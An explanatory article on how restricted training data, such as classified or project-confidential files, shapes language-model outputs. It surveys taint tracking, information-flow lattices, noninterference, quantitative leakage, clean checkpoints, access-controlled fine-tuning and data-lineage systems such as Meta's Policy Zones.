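# Tracing sensitive training data through to model outputs

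## How restricted data enters a model, and what tracing it could mean

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using numbers that its developers have fitted to a very large collection of existing text. Some of that text may be restricted data, which only some people may see or use, such as classified reports, medical records, confidential company files or licensed books. Tracing restricted data means working out which of it, if any, shaped a particular output. A security officer wants to know this when an answer seems to contain something its reader had no clearance for, and a regulator does when a company says it has deleted someone's records from a model.

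Tracing data is fairly easy in an ordinary database, because each record is stored in its own place and the software can log who fetched it. Training a model doesn't keep records separate in this way.

### What training does to a document

Training starts from *training examples*, usually passages of text. Software cuts each passage into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The *loss* is a number for how badly the model did. For a passage z with tokens x₁, x₂, … it is

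L(z, θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A large model has billions of them. If the model gave a probability of 0.02 to the token that really came next, that position adds about 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 it would have added only 0.7.

The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training software computes the average gradient over a small batch of examples and moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, step k is

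θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η gₖ

where gₖ is the batch's average gradient and η sets the size of the step. After K steps the weights are the starting weights minus η(g₀ + g₁ + … + gₖ₋₁) with k = K, a sum of a great many small adjustments. In general no part of the finished weights holds one document and nothing else. The adjustments also depend on each other. The software computes each gradient at the weights that earlier steps produced, so a memo that comes up in the tenth step slightly alters what every later document does to the model.

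Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, on a broad collection of data that comes largely from the web. *Fine-tuning* continues training from a pretrained checkpoint on a smaller, chosen collection, to give the model a speciality or a particular style. Restricted data can enter at either stage. A web crawl may accidentally collect leaked files and personal details, while a company may deliberately fine-tune a model on its own case files. Restricted data can also enter more slowly, when a provider keeps what its users type or upload and trains a later model on it.

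A model can also use text it was not trained on. Software puts a document into the prompt beside the user's question, and the model produces an answer from both. This doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing of the document remains in the model once the software discards the prompt. *Retrieval-augmented generation* automates this by using a search system to find documents relevant to the question and add them to the prompt.

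### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. Commercial models were already used on classified networks, but only to answer questions about material they were given. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres, where the department would combine a copy of a company's model with material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department planned to test this first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts had covered older computer-vision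 models and commercially available data, so this was the first known sign that language-model companies might train their models directly on classified data.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that a model trained on classified records could respond in more detail to a situation that resembles a past one the public never heard about. The safeguards in these accounts nearly all concern the data that goes into the model, including who owns it, who may look at it, and what sort of building it is kept in. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised a risk with the model's outputs. If the whole department shared a model, staff without the right clearance could get classified information from it. Mehta did not expect that information to reach the public, since the models would stay within the military.

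Former intelligence analysts raised much the same objection in Fortune in April. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and an analyst gets access only to what the job requires. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, asked what would happen if every analyst's AI assistant contained all of an agency's secrets. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," said Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. He gave the example of an analyst who covers Iraq and should not see reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. With a shared model, that analyst could ask for the real names of the agency's sources in some part of Asia. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that if you "feed it enough, it knows too much," but a model given less can't do its job.

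Raymond now runs Unstructured, which prepares documents for secure retrieval systems, and so has a commercial interest in arguing against training. Harding and Mehta share the worry but have no such interest. German overstates the danger in saying that the right prompt could reveal any file the model was trained on. Models retain some passages word for word, but most others only as small adjustments to the weights. This does little to reassure a security officer, who doesn't know beforehand which passages a model will retain word for word.

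Retrieval avoids the problem by keeping restricted data outside the model's weights. German gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system first searches a private library of documents that the analyst is allowed to read, indexed by both meaning and keyword. It passes the relevant reports to a commercial model on secure servers, and the model uses them to write an answer. Many such systems erase the questions and answers at the end of the session. If the analyst asked about China, the system would reveal no classified information, because the analyst's library has no classified documents on China and the model was never trained on any.

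Access control works here because each document is still a separate object with its own access rule, which the software can apply before the model receives any text. The software can also log which documents it passes to the model. The log doesn't show which of five reports the model actually drew on, but it gives a short, complete list of the restricted documents that could have come in through the prompt. All this assumes that the weights hold no restricted data to begin with, that the access lists are right, and that nobody saves the sessions as training data for the next model. The drawback is that an assistant that sees a handful of documents at a time will miss patterns that run across thousands of them, and those patterns are a large part of why anyone would want to train on the files.

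As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that the training has begun or that the department has dropped the plan. Most later reports and announcements concern the use of finished models. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026). Its release, issued under its new name, the War Department, refers to deploying the companies' AI on classified networks. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that commercial models were in use on those networks and that the department was replacing one supplier with several. GenAI.mil, the department's in-house chatbot platform, is separate from this classified work. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its approved tools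 on 31 August, for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

Other measures would make such training easier without ordering it:

- The defence act for fiscal year 2026 tells the department to build isolated "AI sandboxes" for experimenting with, training and developing AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.
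- A House bill, H.R. 5167, has a section on bringing policies into line on using classified data to train or refine models, in the text that the site Bill Sponsor carries.
- The cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's AI platform inside the sealed facilities where US agencies keep intelligence, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*.
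- The Energy Department is to receive models that it can customise for its own data, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, comes closest to a general policy. It permits agencies to use "commercially or internally customized AI technologies" and orders joint exchanges of data and models across multiple enclaves (separately secured networks). If a model in such an exchange had trained on one enclave's classified data, its weights would carry some information from it into the others. The public text does not mention training on classified data, but the memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

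### Projects A and B

Harding expects millions of people in business to run into the same problem with less at stake, and a company is a simpler example than a spy agency. Suppose a company fine-tunes a pretrained model on public text and the files of two restricted projects, A and B. Only staff cleared for a project may read its files, so each project's files form a *security domain*, a part of the training data covered by one access rule. Everyone in the company uses the same fine-tuned model. An employee cleared only for A asks when A should hold a customer trial. The model's answer is to avoid 14 May because project B launches that day. Two memos in B's files, memo 1 and memo 2, give that launch date.

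A security officer would surely ask, "Did B's data shape this answer?" That question can mean at least four things, and for the same answer, the reply can be "yes" under some meanings and "no" under others.

**Does the answer depend on B's data at all?** A system has the property security researchers call *noninterference* if no change to B's files could alter what the employee sees when the model is retrained with everything else the same (including the random choices) and asked the same question. *Taint* tracking, a technique from program analysis, looks for dependence by labeling data at its source and passing the label to every value computed from it. Noninterference is a very strict standard. B's files moved the weights, so even an answer about the company's holiday policy rests on probabilities that would be slightly different without those files.

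**Would the answer differ without that data?** This is a question about *influence*. The basic measure, leave-one-out influence, is how much an output changes when one training example is removed and the model is retrained. If the company removes only memo 1, the answer probably stays the same because memo 2 still supplies the date, and the reverse holds for memo 2. Each memo then has almost no influence by itself, although the two together are very likely the reason the date appears in the answer.

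**Does the answer reproduce that data?** A model has *memorised* a training example if it retained the example well enough to reproduce it, or if it handles the example far better because it trained on it. A longer match between an output and a file is stronger evidence of memorisation. A whole paragraph of memo 1 in the answer would be hard to explain without it, whereas "14 May" appears in countless documents and a model could produce it by chance. An answer can also reveal a secret without reproducing any of the data. If the model had only advised the employee to avoid the middle of May, the answer would contain no wording from either memo, but the employee would still have learned something about B.

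**Membership** means that a given memo was in the training set. A company with good records can look this up. Anyone without access to the records has to infer it from the model's behaviour, and statistical tests that attempt this are called *membership inference*. If the memo was in the training set, it could have affected the answer, but membership alone doesn't show whether it did.

The verdicts below are what one would expect, not measurements, and those on influence are the least certain.

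| What the answer contains | Data in question | Depends on it? | Would differ without it? | Reproduces it? | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's launch date | Both memos | Yes | Probably | Yes, the date | Yes |
| B's launch date | Memo 1 alone | Yes | Probably not | Yes, the date | Yes |
| Advice to avoid mid-May, with no reason | Both memos | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| The company's holiday policy | Both memos | Yes, if only in the decimals | Not visibly | No | Yes |
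| B's launch date, after the company left memo 1 out of training | Memo 1 alone | No | No | The date matches | No |

In the last case, the date came from memo 2. An officer who had only memo 1 to compare with the answer would find a match and blame a file that the model never trained on.

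## Taint labels in program analysis

Security engineers developed taint tracking for ordinary programs, in which every step is an explicit instruction that other software can follow. A tracker can protect confidential data by labelling it and raising an alarm when a labelled value is about to leave, for example when a phone app tries to send its user's location to a third party. It can also guard against attacks by labelling incoming data and raising an alarm when that data reaches a dangerous place, such as a system file. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues note in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016) that the technique is common enough to be built into the programming languages Perl and Ruby.

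A *source* is a point where labelled data enters, and a *sink* is a point where a result leaves and the tracker checks its label. In the company with projects A and B, the folder of B's files would be a source, and the screen of an employee cleared only for A would be a sink.

### A label's path through three lines

*Dynamic* taint analysis attaches and updates labels while a program runs. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (2010), wrote down exact rules for it. A tracker follows a *taint policy*, which has three parts:

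- *Introduction* rules decide which data gets a label in the first place. A tracker might label everything that arrives over a network connection and nothing that comes from a trusted settings file.
- *Propagation* rules decide which label a newly computed value takes.
- *Checking* rules decide what happens when a labelled value reaches a sink. Often the tracker simply stops the program.

In the simplest policy the label is a single bit, tainted or untainted. If an operation such as addition combines two values whose taint bits are t₁ and t₂, the result has taint

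t₁ ∨ t₂

which reads "t₁ or t₂". The result is tainted if either operand is. Copying a value copies its taint, and constants written into the program have none.

Schwartz and colleagues work through a program that reads a number from the user, does some arithmetic and then jumps to the instruction at the resulting address:

```
1  x := 2 * get_input()
2  y := 5 + x
3  goto y
```

An outsider who controls that address controls which code runs next, so the policy forbids jumps to tainted addresses. Suppose the user types 20.

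| Line | Value | Taint | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 40 | Tainted | The constant 2 is untainted, but the input is tainted |
| 2 | y = 45 | Tainted | The constant 5 is untainted, but x is tainted |
| 3 | No jump | – | The tracker checks y, finds it tainted and halts the program |

The tracker did not use the numbers 20, 40 and 45. It would have halted the program on any input, because the propagation rule depends only on which values went into an operation, not on what the operation did to them. This keeps the computation needed for tracking low, but it also causes mistakes. Programs for common Intel-style processors often clear a storage slot by combining a value with itself using "exclusive or", written a xor a. The result is always zero, but the basic rule marks it as tainted whenever a is.

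*Over-tainting* means labelling a value that does not meaningfully depend on the source, and *under-tainting* means failing to label a value that does. Some trackers recognise the xor trick and remove the label, but it is hard to decide in general when it is safe to remove a label. Without such removals, labels only accumulate as a program runs, which Schwartz and colleagues call "taint spread". This is an obvious concern for a trained model because its weights are computed from a great many documents.

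### Combining labels from two projects

With a single bit, the company's officer can't tell whether a tainted value came from A's files or B's. Denning had already worked out a more general scheme in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every value belongs to a security class, which serves as its label. An arrow X → Y means information in class X may flow into class Y. An operator ⊕ gives the class of any result computed from values in two classes.

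Denning argued that ⊕ has to produce the *least upper bound* of the two classes, which means two things:

- X → X ⊕ Y and Y → X ⊕ Y. Both inputs may flow into the class of the result.
- If X → Z and Y → Z, then X ⊕ Y → Z. Wherever both inputs may go separately, their combination may go too.

Without the first condition, a rule could allow c := a + b but forbid c := a, which would be absurd because anyone could copy a into c by setting b to zero. The second condition keeps the result from being more restricted than its inputs require. A set of classes with such an operator and a class below all the others forms a *lattice*.

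Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, with one class for every combination of the three. The company needs only four labels: public, A, B and A+B. Its operator works like this:

| ⊕ | public | A | B | A+B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **public** | public | A | B | A+B |
| **A** | A | A | A+B | A+B |
| **B** | B | A+B | B | A+B |
| **A+B** | A+B | A+B | A+B | A+B |

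Public information may flow anywhere. Information labelled A may flow only to A or A+B, and information labelled B only to B or A+B, so nothing may flow between A and B. Information labelled A+B may flow only to A+B.

Suppose project A's budget is 300 and project B's is 500. A program that adds them gets 800, labelled A ⊕ B = A+B. Converting the total to another currency at a public exchange rate leaves the label at A+B. The sink for an employee cleared only for A has label A, and since A+B may not flow to A, the tracker withholds the total. This is the right outcome, because the employee knows A's budget and could subtract it to find B's. But if the program subtracts B's budget from the total, the result is 300, which is A's budget, and the label is still A+B because no calculation lowers a label under this rule.

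With n compartments there are 2ⁿ possible labels, or more than a billion for thirty compartments, but each label is manageable because it lists at most thirty names. A bigger problem is that the list grows with every mixture, so a value computed from all thirty compartments carries all thirty names even if only one made any practical difference.

### Information that passes without copying

Suppose a program reads a value s from B's files, equal to 1 if B launches in May and 0 if it doesn't:

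```
1  copy := s
2  flag := 0
3  if s = 1 then flag := 1
```

Line 1 is an *explicit flow*. The program copies s, and the label B goes with it. Line 3 assigns flag the constant 1, which is public, so the basic rule leaves flag with a public label. Yet anyone who reads flag knows s exactly. This is an *implicit flow*, in which information passes through a choice that the data determines. The advice to avoid mid-May revealed something about B in much the same way.

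A tracker that ignores implicit flows therefore under-taints. Adding the condition's label to every value assigned inside a branch fixes this only when the branch runs. If s is 1, flag gets label B, but if s is 0, the assignment never runs and flag stays public, even though its value of 0 reveals s.

Denning reports a neat program by Fenton that defeats the repair completely. Here a is the secret, and the constants are public:

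```
1  b := false; c := false
2  if not a then c := true
3  if not c then b := true
```

| | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2 | The test fails; c stays false and public | c becomes true and takes a's label |
| Line 3 | The test succeeds; b becomes true and takes c's label, which is public | The test fails; b stays false and public |
| At the end | b is true and public | b is false and public |

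Either way, b ends up equal to the secret but carries the lowest label. In each run, the information travels partly through an assignment that did not happen. In Denning's solution, a compiler reads the whole program beforehand, finds every variable that a branch could change, and inserts an instruction that raises the variable's label whether or not the branch runs. This requires static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Schwartz and colleagues explain more generally that a choice matters because of what would have happened on the other path, and a dynamic tracker follows only one path at a time.

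### The cost of labelling every choice

A taint tracker that follows every branch in a program soon labels almost everything. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) collects reports of this problem. Clause and Orso built Penumbra, a debugging tool that uses taint labels to find which inputs are relevant to a program's failure. When they made it follow branches as well as copies, it marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant. Attariyan and Flinn's tool for finding faulty configuration settings similarly flagged almost every setting as the root cause. Hough and Bell's own study of Penumbra also produced sets of inputs too large to be useful.

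This happens in their example of a function that turns plus signs into spaces, so that "Hello+World" becomes "Hello World". Each input character carries its position, from 0 to 10, as a label, and ideally each output character would carry only the label of the character it came from. But the function also stops with an error if it meets a character that is already a space. Under the standard rule, everything after the plus sign, at position 5, therefore depends on the choice made there. Each letter of "World" gets label 5 as well as its own.

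The extra label has some basis, because a space at position 5 would have stopped the function before it output any of those letters. But a programmer who asks where the letter W came from isn't asking about that kind of influence. Hough and Bell acknowledge this difficulty, calling over-tainting "ill-defined" because the relationships worth reporting vary with the application. Someone debugging a program wants a short list of likely causes and can tolerate missing one. A security officer may prefer a long list to a missed leak, although a list of 15 million inputs would be hard to act on.

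Table lookups raise the same dilemma even without an "if" statement. The program tcpdump, which displays network traffic, uses the first byte of each packet to pick a display routine from a table. If a tracker ignores the label on the table position, an attacker who controls that position can make the program use any untainted entry. If the tracker passes the label on to the lookup's result, it raises an alarm on every non-trivial run of tcpdump, according to Schwartz and colleagues.

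Most debugging and testing tools that use taint ignore branches for this reason. Hough and Bell's alternative shortens the stretch of code over which a branch's label applies and adds a rule of thumb for loops. On tests built from popular Java programs, it had the best F1 score in 43 of 48 cases. The F1 score combines the share of reported labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the tool reports. This is a better compromise, but a high F1 score doesn't guarantee that the tool caught every leak. Schoepe and colleagues add that ignoring implicit flows is especially unsafe with malicious code, because its author can deliberately leak data through the flows that the tracker skips.

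### Noninterference

Another approach defines security by what people can see, regardless of how information moves inside the program. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) did this in *Security Policies and Security Models* with the idea of noninterference. They objected that analysing what could "potentially" flow turns up many cases that can't actually occur.

Their definition treats a system as a machine that users operate with commands. Let w be any sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it, and let ⟦w⟧ᵤ be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w from its starting state. Let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from a group of users G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

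⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦P_G(w)⟧ᵤ  for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

If G is the staff of project B and G′ is the employees without clearance for B, the employees in G′ must see exactly what they would have seen if B's staff had never used the machine.

For a program that takes inputs and gives an output, researchers normally use an equivalent idea. Let f(p, r) be what an uncleared user sees when the public input is p and the restricted input is r. The program has noninterference if

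f(p, r) = f(p, r′)  for every p, r and r′.

Noninterference handles the earlier examples correctly. The value of flag changes when s changes, so a program that shows flag to an uncleared user violates noninterference even though it never copies s. The result of a xor a is zero for every a, so showing it is harmless whatever its label.

Schoepe and colleagues show that the two approaches can disagree in either direction, under their formal account of what taint trackers enforce. A program that prints 1 if a secret h is zero and 2 otherwise leaks whether h is zero, but an ordinary tracker passes it because it prints only constants. A program that prints h if h is zero and the constant 0 otherwise always prints 0, so it reveals nothing about h. A tracker still raises an alarm when h is zero, because the printed value is tainted.

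### One run is not enough

Taint tracking follows a single run, whereas noninterference compares runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) made this difference precise in *Hyperproperties*. They call the sequence of states in one run a *trace*. Some security rules apply to each trace separately. For example, an observer can check the log of a single run to see whether the program wrote to the network after reading a file. A single log isn't enough to check noninterference. If a run with secret 7 prints "yes", that is acceptable if the program prints "yes" for every other secret too, but it is a leak if secret 8 would have made it print "no", and the log of the first run is the same in both cases.

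A *hyperproperty* is a condition on a system's whole set of traces. One example, a close relative of noninterference called observational determinism, appears in Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, as a one-line formula:

∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → **G** (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, l is the public input, o is the output, and **G** means "at every moment". In words, any two runs with the same public input must always show the same output.

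Two runs are enough to prove a violation. Ruling out violations by testing would take a run for every possible secret with each public input, or about 4.3 billion runs per public input for a 32-bit secret. In *self-composition*, an analyst instead proves that two copies of the program, given equal public inputs and any secrets, always produce the same outputs. Software can do this automatically for a system with finitely many states. The check takes little computation relative to the number of states, but that number can double with every extra bit of memory. For a trained model, the second run would also require training the model again.

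To avoid leaking a secret, a system that chooses its outputs at random must produce each output with the same probability whatever the secret is. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule about possible outputs alone. But if it picks each of the three options with equal probability, it prints 1 in two thirds of runs when the secret is 1, and in only one third when the secret is 0. An observer who can query it repeatedly will soon work out the secret.

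Even a proven violation shows only that restricted data can change what an uncleared user sees, whereas a correct taint label identifies the source of a particular value.

### Counting the bits that pass

Many useful programs have to break noninterference. A password checker must reject wrong passwords, and each rejection reveals that the guess is not the password. *Quantitative information flow* therefore measures how much a program reveals. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, treats noninterference as the special case where that amount is zero.

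The usual unit is the bit, and the basic relation, as Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), puts it, is "initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty". The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a quantity X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

Suppose a program takes a secret 32-bit number x, with all values equally likely, and computes y = x mod 2, which is 0 if x is even and 1 if x is odd. The secret has 32 bits of entropy. Someone who sees y can rule out half the possible values, which leaves 2³¹ equally likely ones, or 31 bits of entropy, so the program has leaked exactly one bit. Yet y gets the same taint label as a complete copy of x would.

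| Program | Taint on y under the basic rule | Bits leaked | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| y := 0 | Untainted | 0 | 32 |
| y := x xor x | Tainted | 0 | 32 |
| y := x mod 2 | Tainted | 1 | 31 |
| if x is odd then y := 1 else y := 0 | Untainted | 1 | 31 |
| y := the last five bits of x | Tainted | 5 | 27 |
| y := x | Tainted | 32 | 0 |

The third and fourth programs give the same output for every x, but only one gets a label, because the label depends on how the programmer wrote the calculation. Whether a program leaks x depends only on its output.

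Counting bits has its own weakness, because Shannon entropy is an average. Smith compares two programs, described here for a 32-bit secret. The first prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last five bits. The first leaks about 4.2 bits on average and the second leaks 5, so the first appears safer by this measure even though it reveals the whole secret one time in eight. With the second, an attacker always has only one chance in about 134 million of guessing the secret at the first try.

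Smith proposes measuring uncertainty by the probability V that the best first guess is correct. The uncertainty, called *min-entropy*, is log₂(1/V). By this measure, the first program leaks about 29 bits and the second still leaks 5. When all secrets are equally likely and the program is deterministic, the leak is log₂ of the number of possible outputs, so x mod 2 again leaks one bit.

All these figures depend on what the observer already knew. An employee who thinks B's launch is equally likely to fall on any day of the year gains log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, from learning that it is on 14 May, and about 3.6 bits from learning only that it is in May. A colleague who had already heard that the launch would come between March and May gains only about 6.5 bits from the exact date and about 1.6 from the month.

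## What taint rules say about a trained model

Training software is an ordinary program, so the rules for propagating taint apply to it as well. For a training example z whose loss has the gradient ∇L(w; z), each step changes the weights w as follows:

w ← w − η∇L(w; z)

The software computes the new weights from the old weights and the example, so under Denning's operator

label(new w) = label(old w) ⊕ label(z)

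After many training steps, the weights carry the combined label of every example so far. For the company with projects A and B, that label is A+B.

### One restricted example and two weights

Suppose a model predicts a number from two inputs as ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its loss is ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the correct answer, so the gradient for weight wᵢ is (ŷ − y)xᵢ. After some training on public data, both weights are 1. The model then trains on one example from B's files and two public examples, with a learning rate η of 0.5. The last column gives the weights from a second run without B's example.

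| Step | Example | Prediction | New weights | Label | Weights without B's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (1, 1) | Public | (1, 1) |
| 1 | B: x = (1, 0), y = 3 | 1 | (2, 1) | B | (1, 1) |
| 2 | Public: x = (1, 1), y = 2 | 3 | (1.5, 0.5) | B | (1, 1) |
| 3 | Public: x = (0, 1), y = 1 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.75) | B | (1, 1) |

B's example changes only w₁, because its x₂ is zero. A precise tracker might therefore leave w₂ public after step 1. But in step 2, the model uses w₁ to make a prediction on a public example, and the error in that prediction changes w₂. B's information has now spread to both weights. Every later answer uses these weights, so every later answer carries the label B. For the input (1, 0), the model now answers 1.5, where it would have answered 1 without B's example.

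More public training never removes the label, but in this model it reduces the effect of the restricted data. Each further pass over the two public examples shrinks the gap between the runs by a quarter. After 20 passes in total, the answer for (1, 0) is about 1.002 and still has the label B. The effect fades because the two public examples together determine both weights. A large model may never be trained on public text that contradicts what it learned from a restricted memo, so the memo's effect may not fade.

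### "Every output is tainted, so taint tells us nothing"

It is tempting to conclude from this that taint is useless for trained models. The argument goes:

1. Every training step adds its example's label to the weights.
2. No later step removes a label.
3. The model computes every output from the weights, so every output carries the label of all the restricted data.
4. A label that every output carries can't distinguish one output from another.
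5. Therefore taint tells us nothing.

Each training step taints only the weights it changes. Many developers fine-tune with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Only the adapter takes the new label, and removing the adapter restores the original model. Some designs go further and use separate modules for each security domain, as *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) describes. However, every answer depends on the adapter while it is switched on.

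The propagation rule never removes a label, but people can. Security researchers call a deliberate decision to widen access *declassification*. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an operator could declassify a model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result. The operator would have to decide how strict a limit is enough.

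The claim about every output holds for any single checkpoint saved after restricted training began, but not for earlier ones. The label can't distinguish between a single checkpoint's outputs. The answer that reveals B's launch date and the answer about holiday policy both carry A+B. Wutschitz and colleagues similarly conclude that an output from a jointly fine-tuned model can be attributed with certainty only to the entire dataset. This limitation is a serious failure if the aim is to identify the file behind an answer.

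Taint is still informative because different models can carry different labels, and those labels are enough to decide who may use each model.

### Checkpoints from before the restricted data

If a company saves a checkpoint before training on the first restricted batch, and all the training data up to that point was public, the checkpoint is clean. No change to B's files could alter its weights or answers, so the company can give it to people who lack clearance.

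The exception is an implicit flow, where restricted data guides the training without being part of it. A developer might use B's files to filter the public data, order the examples, or pick the best checkpoint. Suppose the developer has 16 checkpoints, all trained on public data, and releases the one that does best on B's files. That choice depends on B's files, but it can reveal at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits about them. Filtering could in principle reveal far more, up to 12.8 million bits if it involves a yes-or-no decision about each of 12.8 million public images.

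In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such filtering leaks in practice, using a public pool of that size. One common method scores each public image by its similarity to the nearest private image and keeps the top scorers. From the kept images alone, the researchers could tell whether a candidate image was in the private set, if it was the nearest match for at least one public image. In one set of medical images, fewer than 2% met that condition, so most were safe.

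Attacking a model trained on the selected images was harder because it required planting images with odd captions in the public pool, each chosen so that the filter would keep it only if a particular private image was in the private set. With 100 private satellite images, this attack identified 21.4% of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of other images. Training a model for every trial would have taken too much compute, so the researchers showed separately that models pick up the planted captions, then counted which planted images the filter kept. Another filtering method, which averages over all the private images, leaked much less unless the private set was small. An outsider who can't plant images would find the attack on the final model much harder, but a developer who wants to call a checkpoint clean still needs a record of what guided the choice of data.

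### Only users cleared for all of it

*Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, turns the combined label into an access rule. It proposes that a company may give a user a fine-tuned model only if that user is authorised to read every document in the fine-tuning data. Anything the model leaks from those documents is then something the user was already allowed to read.

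The rule guarantees noninterference, which Wutschitz and colleagues apply to groups of users. Under this condition, changing files that the group can't read must not change the probability of any answer. A model fine-tuned only on files that everyone in the group may read meets the condition, but a model fine-tuned on all the files generally does not.

The drawback is that training a model on more documents can reduce the number of people allowed to use it. Suppose a company of 100 people has 20 documents that everyone can read. Another 200 belong to project A, which has 30 staff, and 300 belong to project B, which has 10 staff. Five people work on both projects.

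| Who gets the model | Documents it can train on | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 staff | 20 | 2,000 |
| A's 30 staff | 220 | 6,600 |
| B's 10 staff | 320 | 3,200 |
| The 5 people on both | 520 | 2,600 |

Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the combination with the largest number of people multiplied by number of documents, which here means building the model for A's staff. Finding the best combination is computationally very hard in general. Their shortcut takes each existing access list, collects every document that everyone on it can read, and then adds anyone else who can read all of those documents. Microsoft uses a version of this in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own data.

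The shortcut works well when a few access lists cover most files, as is common in companies. It doesn't help much when permissions change often. If one of A's 30 staff loses access to a single training document, the rule requires the company to revoke that person's access to the model or retrain it.

Whether fine-tuning is worth this trouble depends on the task. Bhatt and colleagues argue that it embeds specialist knowledge better than retrieval does, but Wutschitz and colleagues found the opposite when they used GPT-3 to predict the abstracts of scientific papers. They measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. On one of the two collections they tested, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 10.5 when given the first quarter of an abstract and asked to predict the rest. Fine-tuning on all the papers lowered this only to 10.3, while retrieving passages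 from other papers by the abstract's authors lowered it to 9.5. GPT-3 is an old model and this is a narrow test, but it shows that a system can obey access rules without performing worse.

### Classified information in new words

The US government passes labels on through *derivative classification*, the marking of new material that contains information someone has already classified. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Derivative classification*, which follows the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), defines it to include "paraphrasing, restating or generation in new form", so changing the wording doesn't remove the need for a label.

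When a document draws on several sources, the rule for classifying it resembles Denning's operator. Under NASA's version, *Use of derivative classification* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the writer carries forward the relevant markings and generally the longest period of classification among the sources, and lists those sources. But the rule applies to information, not to everything that a secret might have affected. An analyst who has spent years reading secret reports can write an unclassified note about parking, whereas a strict taint rule would make that note secret.

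This is much closer to what a security officer wants from a model. An answer that gives B's launch date in new words would need a label, and an answer about holiday policy would not. But someone has to recognise the information. An older regulation, the Department of Defense's *Derivative Classification*, requires the writer to analyse what the material "contains or reveals" and compare it with official guidance or the markings on the sources. It forbids relying on memory alone. A person can keep a list of sources while writing a report, but a model answering from its weights has no such list. A reviewer would have to compare each answer with the restricted files, and might easily miss a vague hint such as the advice to avoid mid-May.

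### Meta's labels on datasets and models

Meta's Policy Zones system tracks labels at a coarser level, across the company's datasets and programs. It mostly controls what engineers may use data for. Meta (2024) explains it with a made-up rule that banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. An engineer labels the source as banana data, and the system checks each flow out of it. If the purpose is allowed, the destination gets the same label; otherwise, the system blocks the flow.

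In the system Meta (2025) describes, data about messages, such as delivery times, carries the label MESSAGING_DATA. When a training job for a spam filter reads that data, the job, any intermediate tables and the finished model all take the label. The system checks whole tables and jobs and doesn't follow individual rows through the gradients. Meta's *Scaling privacy infrastructure for GenAI product innovation* (2025) adds that a job may start only if all its training data is permitted for the purpose, and that records link each table to the checkpoints trained on it. A profile accompanying Jha and Aydin (2026), in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, refers to billions of connections in the map of these links.

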